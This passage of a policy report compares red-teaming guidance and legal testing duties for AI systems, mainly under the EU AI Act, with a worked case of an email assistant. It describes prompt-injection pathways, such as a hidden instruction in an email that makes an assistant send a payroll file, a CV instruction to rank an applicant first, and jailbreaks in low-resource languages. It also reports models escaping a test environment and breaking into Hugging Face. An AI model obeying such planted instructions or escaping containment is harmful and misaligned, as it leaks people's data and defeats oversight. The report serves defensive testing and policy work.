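Huang deliberately leaves out threat modelling, the ranking of risks, ordinary application security, weaknesses of a model in isolation, and repairs. For threat modelling, the guide refers readers to MAESTRO, a separate framework for agents, and for attacks on models to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide*. These are fair limits for a manual aimed at specialists, but a team that starts with this guide will have many tests and no basis for choosing among them. If it spreads ten days evenly over twelve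 categories, each gets less than a day, while the email attack alone might need four.

Huang also seems to disagree with CISA. Huang says that testing agents needs new approaches because agents act on their own, respond differently to identical inputs and interact with complicated systems. But the same guide says that agents should be treated like any other code in production, and it lists secure coding, network security and interface testing among the skills testers should carry over, so the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. Both kinds of testing matter because EchoLeak, for example, combined a new kind of attack with an old kind of web flaw, and a team that followed only one side's advice would have found only one of the two.

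OWASP's own manual of October 2026 overlaps with Huang's guide but covers the whole exercise, from planning to repairs. Six government agencies issued joint guidance on agentic AI in May 2026, and in November NIST (2026) published a draft of its attack taxonomy that focuses on agents, with comments open until 18 December.

### Which documents help a team choose

The table compares the documents on the four questions. It leaves out the drafts and the unfinished ISO parts, because their answers may change.

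| Document and status | Who tests | Which attackers | When to repeat | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023, voluntary, revision in draft) | Independent assessors or staff who did not build the system | Left to the organisation | Regularly | Documented results on security and resilience |
| NIST's AI 600-1 (2024, voluntary) | Experts, the public, both, or people with AI, but not the model's developers | A list of attacks and misuses | At a regular cadence | Results with further analysis, in no set format |
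| CISA's paper (2024, advice) | A third party | Left to software-testing practice | Left to software-testing practice | Left to software-testing practice |
| White House framework (August 2026, voluntary, unpublished) | Federal agencies | Not public | Not public | Assessments shared "as appropriate" |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (2025, voluntary standard) | Developers, then operators, preferably with independent testers | People who misuse or manipulate the system or extract data | After every major update | Flaws and fixes, under a public disclosure policy |
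| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 (2025, voluntary specification) | Whoever the organisation's test process assigns | None in particular, since the team starts from risks | Across the system's life | Records in the 29119 format |
| Cloud Security Alliance and OWASP AI Exchange guide (2025, industry advice) | An expert team, internal or external | Twelve categories of threat to agents | Continuously, before and after deployment | Technical findings without a ranking |
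| OWASP's manual (2026, industry advice) | A team chosen during planning | Those that the team identifies while mapping the attack surface | After changes, with stored attacks | Severity, success rates and gaps in coverage |

Only AI 600-1 and the documents in the last two rows give a team much help with attack pathways. AI 600-1 is a checklist that makes it harder to forget a class of attack. Huang's guide turns classes of attack on agents into tests a team can run. The OWASP manual explains how to develop a set of attack scenarios for an unfamiliar system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide works through the same process in more detail and is the best guide for beginners learning to turn a concern into an attack scenario.

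The other documents mainly tell an organisation to test. ETSI and ISO come closest to doing more, because ETSI requires a threat analysis and ISO starts from risk, but both rely on the team to know what an attacker might do. This is partly deliberate, because a standard takes years to agree and must stay valid for years afterwards, while a list of promising attacks can go out of date in months.

The drawback is that a company can comply with very little effort. It could hire an independent tester, run last year's public attacks on the assistant before deployment and after each major update, and file the results in the prescribed format. The company could then answer every question about procedure well, but a stranger might still be able to get the payroll file by sending one email. A buyer who wants to know whether a test was any good should therefore ask for the threat model and the list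 of pathways, including those that nobody tried, before asking which standard the supplier followed.

The documents work best in combination for the company with ten days. It could write its scenarios with the Japanese guide, check them against AI 600-1 for missing classes of attack, and borrow test procedures for agents from Huang. It could then use ETSI's rule on major updates to decide when to start again. The NIST framework and ISO's part 2 are more useful to a large organisation with risk and test departments, because they fit red-teaming into procedures that those departments already follow.

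## Legal duties to test AI systems against attack

The European Union's AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing only for the most advanced general-purpose models. A system built on such a model, like a company's email assistant, falls under other rules, most of which require the system to be secure but let the company choose how to test it.

### Article 55 and the most advanced models

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. Providers must also conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms that stem from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model carries such risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

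The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice assumed that this would cover five to 15 providers. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

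The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, under a transitional rule described in the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the duty on 2 August 2026, a year after it took effect. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order corrective measures (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, a Commission spokesman said the office could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

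The office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It will therefore probably rely mostly on providers' written accounts of their own tests.

#### Models that nobody has released

In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Zhang (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, argues that the EU AI Act may not cover such cases. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

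Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces the EU AI Act's explanatory text, which calls for evaluations "in particular" before a model first goes on the market. The duty usually also covers a model offered only inside the provider's own product, since the Commission generally treats that model as marketed too. It is less clear whether the duty covers a powerful model that a developer uses internally and never intends to sell.

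### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides much of the detail that Article 55 omits about who should attack the model and for how long. Its Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These four risks do not include attacks on a single company, such as an email that makes its assistant leak a payroll file.

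The chapter lists red-teaming only as one example of an evaluation method, alongside benchmarks and uplift studies, but it requires signatories to test their safeguards under adversarial pressure such as jailbreaks. Evaluators must also be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. Signatories therefore have to decide who those people are, which amounts to writing part of a threat model.

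| Subject | What signatories commit to |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | Qualified internal teams, plus independent outsiders unless an exception applies |
| Access | Adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the model's internal workings |
| Time | Enough to design, run and analyse the tests; at least 20 business days is appropriate for most |
| Reporting | A Model Report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market |

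A signatory can go without outside evaluators if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed the process, or if the signatory searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code's vaguest commitment concerns access. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not define what "appropriate" access means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access and little time.

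The Model Report must describe how the signatory ran and scored each evaluation, what access evaluators had, and all the results that matter for understanding the risks. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples will usually miss a rare failure. If an attack works in 1% of attempts, the chance that five random samples include a success is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and signatories must include any record that materially affects the understanding of a risk.

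Some testing continues after release. Signatories give independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and to versions with fewer safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days. Signatories also update the report when a change undermines their case that the model is safe enough. For their most capable models, they update it at least every six months, with some exceptions.

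#### What signing does

Providers can choose whether to follow the Code, but they must comply with Article 55 either way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, which should mean less paperwork than proving it another way. Providers that don't sign must convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

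The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, states that signing does not create a legal presumption that a provider complies. A signatory that runs a poor test can therefore still breach Article 55.

### Article 15 and high-risk systems

Article 15 applies only to AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, not to models. These systems include software that screens job applicants and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, a system must cope with errors and faults, and must resist outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality.

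Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to achieve a result, which is that their high-risk systems resist attacks by outsiders. Article 9 requires them to test those systems before sale, but it does not require anyone to imitate an attacker. A provider that tested only on a benchmark of ordinary cases would have little evidence that its system meets Article 15, even though such testing could satisfy a careless reading of both articles.

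The Digital Omnibus postponed these requirements:

- They apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment.
- They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

A system put on the market before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. New copies of the unchanged design are also exempt, so a provider that starts selling a recruitment tool in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

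Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. The provider still has to show accuracy and robustness separately.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack safeguards that are reasonable given how users might get around them. A provider that has never tried to defeat its image filter will struggle to show that the filter is adequate, so the ban is a strong reason to attack a system before release. The Omnibus recognises red-teaming for compliance as a legitimate activity even for child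 abuse material, but the defence depends on national law, so a team needs legal advice before it starts.

### How a standard could specify the test

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the EU's Official Journal lists the standard, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume the company complies with the parts of the law that the standard covers.

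A standard could turn "resist outsiders" into a specific test. For an agent that reads email, it might require that 300 independently written hostile messages, sent through the whole system from an outside account, cause no leaks. Passing would support an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of that kind of attack. The standard would also need to cover attackers who adapt, or companies would prepare only for the 300 messages.

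No such harmonised standard for adversarial testing appears to exist yet under either article. Parliament and the Council cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Article 53* still lets providers rely on codes of practice until a harmonised standard appears. ETSI's EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of conformity merely by being a European standard. For now, providers have to choose their own tests and justify their choice.

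### Laws outside the EU

California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can choose how to test their models, but they must follow their own frameworks, so a developer that commits in its framework to red-teaming every model is legally bound to do so. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach.

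According to Zhang, Illinois goes further because its law applies to the development of a model as well as its release, and because it relies on yearly third-party audits. Auditors can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but they don't necessarily attack the model themselves.

Article 32 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to identify, assess and reduce the risks of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a security assessment for services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Neither provision mentions adversarial testing or requires companies to publish a safety policy, but a regulator could still expect adversarial testing as part of the assessment.

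### A worked case: the model and the email assistant

Suppose an American developer has trained a model using 3 × 10^25 operations and plans to release it in the EU on 1 June 2027. A Belgian company will build an email assistant on the model for its own staff.

#### The model's provider

The developer is above the threshold, so Article 55 applies. If it has signed the Code, it writes scenarios for the four listed risks and any others it identifies, has its own team test the model, and looks for outside evaluators. The Model Report is due by 1 June, unless the AI Office accepts an interim version and a short delay. A 20-day public call for evaluators followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, so the call should open by early April, or earlier if the developer wants time to fix any problems.

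Under Article 53, the developer must also give the Belgian company documentation that explains the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer must give its test results to the AI Office on request, but the article does not give the company a general right to see them. If the documentation is inadequate, the company can complain to the AI Office through the channel Gao describes for businesses that build on others' models.

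#### The company with the assistant

Under the AI Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it and supplies it or puts it into use under their own name. A deployer is whoever uses it. The Belgian company is both, because it builds the assistant and its own staff use it. If it had bought a finished assistant, it would normally be only a deployer.

An assistant that finds messages and drafts replies is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, so Article 15 does not apply and the Act does not oblige the company to red-team it. The developer's tests of the model do not replace tests of the assistant.

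Data protection law does require some testing. The payroll file contains personal data, so Article 32 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires security appropriate to the risk, including, where appropriate, a process for regularly testing whether the protections work. The article doesn't mention red-teaming, but a test of this assistant that never included a hostile email would be hard to defend.

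If the company later has the assistant rank job applicants by their emails, that new function would have to meet Article 15 from 2 December 2027, because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. An applicant could hide an instruction in a CV telling the assistant to rank that person first. Article 15 covers this kind of outside manipulation, and the company would be responsible for preventing it, even though the weakness lies partly in the developer's model.

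To test for this, the company may need more than ordinary access to the model. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs. The company should reach this agreement before it builds the ranking function, while it can still choose another supplier.

The AI Office supervises the developer's model, and would usually also supervise an assistant that the developer built on it. The Belgian company's assistant would normally fall to national authorities, because the company uses somebody else's model. Many countries were slow to set up these authorities. Gao reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission about their single point of contact for market surveillance.

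## How exercises and guidance influence each other

Agencies often publish guidance some months after running a red-teaming exercise, but this timing is weak evidence that the exercise led to the guidance. Better evidence of influence is an exercise plan that names the guidance it used, or guidance that cites a test and explains what its writers learned from it. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide easily meets this standard, because the Institute tried out its own procedure on a chatbot and published the results, but the American evidence is less consistent.

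### The CAMLIS exercise

The clearest American case of guidance shaping an exercise is a red-teaming exercise held in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security in Arlington, Virginia. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), the exercise aimed to assess the weaknesses of several AI products and the security of the companies behind them. It also aimed to find out how useful NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1, was as a framework for such a test. NIST had published the profile only three months earlier.

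Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran the exercise with a US government partner. Kennedy and colleagues call this partner "undisclosed", but Axios' *Government-backed program recruiting a team to stress-test AI* (2024) had already identified it as NIST.

The testers qualified through an online contest open to any US resident aged 18 or over. It enrolled 457 people, and the organisers chose the CAMLIS team from the 30 highest scorers. One of them, who has a PhD in the humanities, writes in *Red Teaming 2* that plain language was often enough to get around the safeguards.

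The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* lists the systems that four companies supplied for the test: Meta's Llama model, the modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars and a security product from Robust Intelligence. Two teams of testers tried to make the systems misbehave in ways that fell under six risk categories. They also had to judge how well each category worked as a guide to testing each system.

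Kennedy and colleagues don't say how many attacks succeeded, but according to The Decoder, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. For example, Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Other systems revealed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The number of attempts isn't public, so the success rate is unknown, and some of the 139 may be variations on the same trick.

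The Decoder reports that the testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. If a tester got an avatar to read out a false claim about a vaccine, for instance, one colleague might count any false claim as a violation, while another might count only claims that would probably deceive somebody. Their totals for that category would then measure different things. The organisers had designed the exercise partly around the criticism that popular lists of risks are too general, so they expected this result. Outsiders can't check which categories failed or why, because the red team's report never came out, as the same participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025).

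The Decoder reports that people familiar with the matter told WIRED the reason was fear of a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI action plan called for much the same testing. It also directed NIST to revise its risk framework and remove terms such as "misinformation". Neither instruction is evidence that the exercise had any influence. The instruction to NIST shows that categories can change for reasons unrelated to test results, which makes findings from before and after the change harder to compare.

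The profile therefore had a documented influence on the exercise, but no public document appears to show the reverse. NIST staff may well have read the report or talked to the testers, since *Red Teaming 2*'s author met several of them at the conference.

### What NIST took from its own pilot

The online contest is better documented publicly. It was a partnership with the pilot of ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a NIST research programme. In its *ARIA Application Teams Orientation*, NIST told companies from the start that the results "may inform guidelines, tools, measurement methods, and metrics".

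The pilot used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones (NIST, 2025). Testers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private or dangerous information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore a user's allergies and a travel planner give false directions, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu. An application also failed if it withheld information it was supposed to give, so it could not pass by refusing every request.

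Even with such simple tasks, annotators found it hard to decide what counted as a failure. They read 508 conversations from the pilot, which included ordinary use and prepared prompts as well as red-teaming. In one set of 741 judgements on whether the application had broken its rules, they answered "unable to determine" 111 times (15%). A set of 267 calibrated judgements contained only "yes" and "no". Agreeing on criteria may have removed the doubt, although this set might also have contained easier cases.

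According to the report, NIST worked out which questions measured which quality of an application only after testing ended in the pilot. For later rounds, it plans to do this while writing the questions and to develop ways of showing how uncertain the scores are.

NIST lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which describes the parts of an ARIA-style evaluation. Five of its seven authors also worked on the pilot report. This is good evidence that an exercise led to guidance, but because the guidance is about how to organise an evaluation, it doesn't show that any particular attack changed NIST's advice on securing a system.

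### From CAISI's tests to its work on guidelines

CAISI's hijacking tests of January 2025 had a more modest documented effect. They helped to justify CAISI's request a year later for information from the public about the security of AI agents. The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites the tests as evidence that agent hijacking is a real risk.

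The request covered agents that can change something outside themselves, for instance by sending an email. It excluded ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI asked how to assess a particular agent, given that not every threat applies to every system. It also asked what a model's developer should tell companies that build agents on the model, and which disclosures might create new weaknesses. A company testing an email assistant would want answers to these questions. CAISI said only that the responses "may inform" its work, which includes evaluations, research and technical guidelines.

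The request does not mention the Gray Swan competition, in which hundreds of people tried to hijack agents in late 2025. In a separate post, CAISI says it helped design the analysis and was to receive data from the competition, including the participants' attack strategies. It planned to use the data to give feedback on the design of future competitions and improve its own security measurements. The post doesn't mention writing guidelines. Using the attacks to improve later tests is sensible because they may soon be out of date.

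CAISI launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, after the tests, the competition and the publication of the request for information. The public could still respond to the request until 9 March, so the full set of responses can't have prompted the launch. The tests may have helped persuade CAISI that agents needed standards, but the order of events alone doesn't show that they did.

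In May, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) reported in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also thought that established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. Their suggestions for the government included providing practical guidance, helping with information sharing and promoting standards. Respondents volunteered, and CAISI had particularly invited agent developers, companies that use agents and security researchers. Their agreement therefore shows what people in the field want, but may not represent the views of all companies with agents.

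The next major document was the draft attack taxonomy of November 2026, which focuses on agents. NIST says the draft drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and research by NIST's own specialists. That research could include the hijacking tests, but NIST doesn't mention the tests or the competition in its announcement.

There are also links between the people involved. The draft updates the 2025 taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. NIST lists Maia Hamin, who co-wrote the summary of responses, as the draft's author. NIST also describes a single Agent Security team that red-teams agents and develops guidelines. People who have watched an attack succeed will probably write different advice from people who have only read about it, so some influence is likely, but these links don't show what it was. A recommendation in the final taxonomy that cites a result from the competition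 would be stronger evidence.

### What a category label shows

Guidance also influences exercises through the software testers use. The red-teaming agent built by Dheekonda and colleagues automatically labels each finding with categories from OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue and NIST's risk framework. This is known as compliance mapping. A dashboard lets a manager click through from a project's overall risk to a single hostile prompt.

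Labels save testers some tedious work, help engineers look up known defences, and can reveal that a team has forgotten a whole class of attack. But the three sources describe different things. OWASP's list covers kinds of risk, ATLAS covers what attackers do, and much of NIST's framework is about how an organisation manages risk. A successful jailbreak with a NIST label is therefore evidence about the model and doesn't show that the company follows the framework.

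A label on a test shows that the team tried something in that category, but not that it tried the pathway a real attacker would choose. Suppose a company tests its email assistant in three categories and gets these hypothetical results.

| Category | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 typed orders to ignore the system prompt | The assistant obeyed none |
| Disclosure of confidential data | 100 requests for salaries | The file store refused access every time |
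| Misuse of tools | 100 requests to send a file to a stranger | The application blocked every message |

The dashboard shows full coverage, with 300 tests and no successful attacks. However, the software ran every test through the chat window, from a junior clerk's account, and with a stranger as the recipient of any message.

Suppose an outsider is exchanging emails with the payroll manager about an invoice. The outsider sends a question about it, with a hidden instruction to attach the salary list to any reply. The manager asks the AI assistant to answer the question. The assistant follows the hidden instruction and opens the payroll file, which the manager is allowed to see. It then sends the list to the outsider, who is the person the manager meant to reply to. The outsider now has the salary list, even though the file store and the application's check on recipients both worked as designed.

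An attack can enter through the chat window or an email, the user may or may not have access to the file, and the recipient can be a stranger or a known contact. That makes eight combinations, and all 300 tests used the same one. Another 3,000 tests of the same kind would make the dashboard look better but leave the other seven combinations untested. The team could make these gaps visible by recording the entry point, the user's permissions and the type of recipient next to each label.

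Software is unlikely to find the gaps by itself. *Revisiting AI Red Teaming*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that an automation framework can't determine which failures a team should look for. Such a framework can also handle only certain kinds of input. Classifying a result may take a person too. At one public event, GRT 2, judges worked through the weekend to assess each report by hand.

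Managers may be more tempted than testers to trust a full dashboard. In *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, compliance consultant Marks (2026) warns that completing a process is different from understanding an evaluation. Marks was writing about TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework for evaluating AI that NIST opened for comment in August 2026.

### Who decides what counts as a failure

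A longer list of categories would not satisfy every critic. For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They found that most exercises follow the same plan: gather some critical thinkers, give them access to a system, ask them to make it misbehave, usually by writing prompts, and use the evidence to fix the system and test later models.

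Singh and colleagues object that this looks only at a system that has already been built, so the public can report what is wrong with it but has little say in what gets built or what counts as a failure. The CAMLIS exercise partly fits this description, because the testers received finished products and categories NIST had already written. They could criticise the categories, but the public has learned little about their criticism because their report never came out.

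The narrow focus on prompts can also hide the cause of a failure. Singh and colleagues cite research on the part routine practices played in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In military and security work, red teams often examine an organisation's habits as well as its equipment. For the email assistant, a red team would ask who decided that it could open the payroll file and whether anybody had objected, which testers cannot learn from hostile prompts.

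This criticism applies strongly to exercises that consist only of prompting, but less to guidance in general, because NIST's framework and the Japanese guide both deal with how an organisation works. Interviews and observation are a good way to learn how practitioners think, but they can't show how often following guidance makes a team miss a serious weakness.

Singh and colleagues do see some value in public events, which teach people how AI systems fail. They want discussion of safety to start from the harm people experience in everyday life, early enough to affect the design. An exercise in late 2024 went a little way in this direction, when Humane Intelligence and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested models for bias across nine countries and their languages. Kennedy and colleagues report that it produced data for new benchmarks, which the Singapore government is pursuing.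 Several of them work for the organisations that ran the exercise, so their account is not independent.

### The case for common guidance

Without guidance, each team decides for itself what red-teaming means. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* found no consensus on its scope, structure or criteria, and warned that using the term to answer every regulatory concern verged on "security theater". Others wanted NIST to settle some of these questions. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) pointed to open questions about what red-teaming involves and how to do it. The policy institute IAPS asked NIST to define the different types of red-teaming in its *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (2024).

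Common guidance can make results easier to compare. If two suppliers use "prompt injection" for the same thing, a buyer can at least tell whether both tested for it. Comparing their scores takes much more than shared terms. The ARIA pilot used the same method to give its travel planner a risk score of 2.88 out of 10 and its meal planner 6.30, but NIST warns that comparing the two is not meaningful because the applications and tasks were different. Guidance that standardises only the category names will therefore make scores look more comparable than they are.

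The argument that guidance sets a minimum standard of practice seems stronger. Kennedy and colleagues note that companies that build applications may be unable or unwilling to test them and may just trust the underlying model. A small company with no security specialist is better off with a list of attacks and a procedure than with nothing. The danger is that teams will do only the minimum. Guidance could reduce that danger by recommending that teams spend part of their time on attacks outside the listed categories and report what they tried.

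Common guidance also makes it easier to hold organisations to account. If a company says it followed a published procedure, a customer or regulator can ask which steps it left out. This works only if outsiders can see the results. At CAMLIS, the testers had a published framework and wrote a report, but neither NIST nor the four companies had to answer for the findings in public. Guidance on public exercises should therefore require the organisers to agree before testing starts on who will publish the report, when, and what they may withhold. The EU's code of practice already has a similar rule limiting how long developers can delay independent evaluators' findings.
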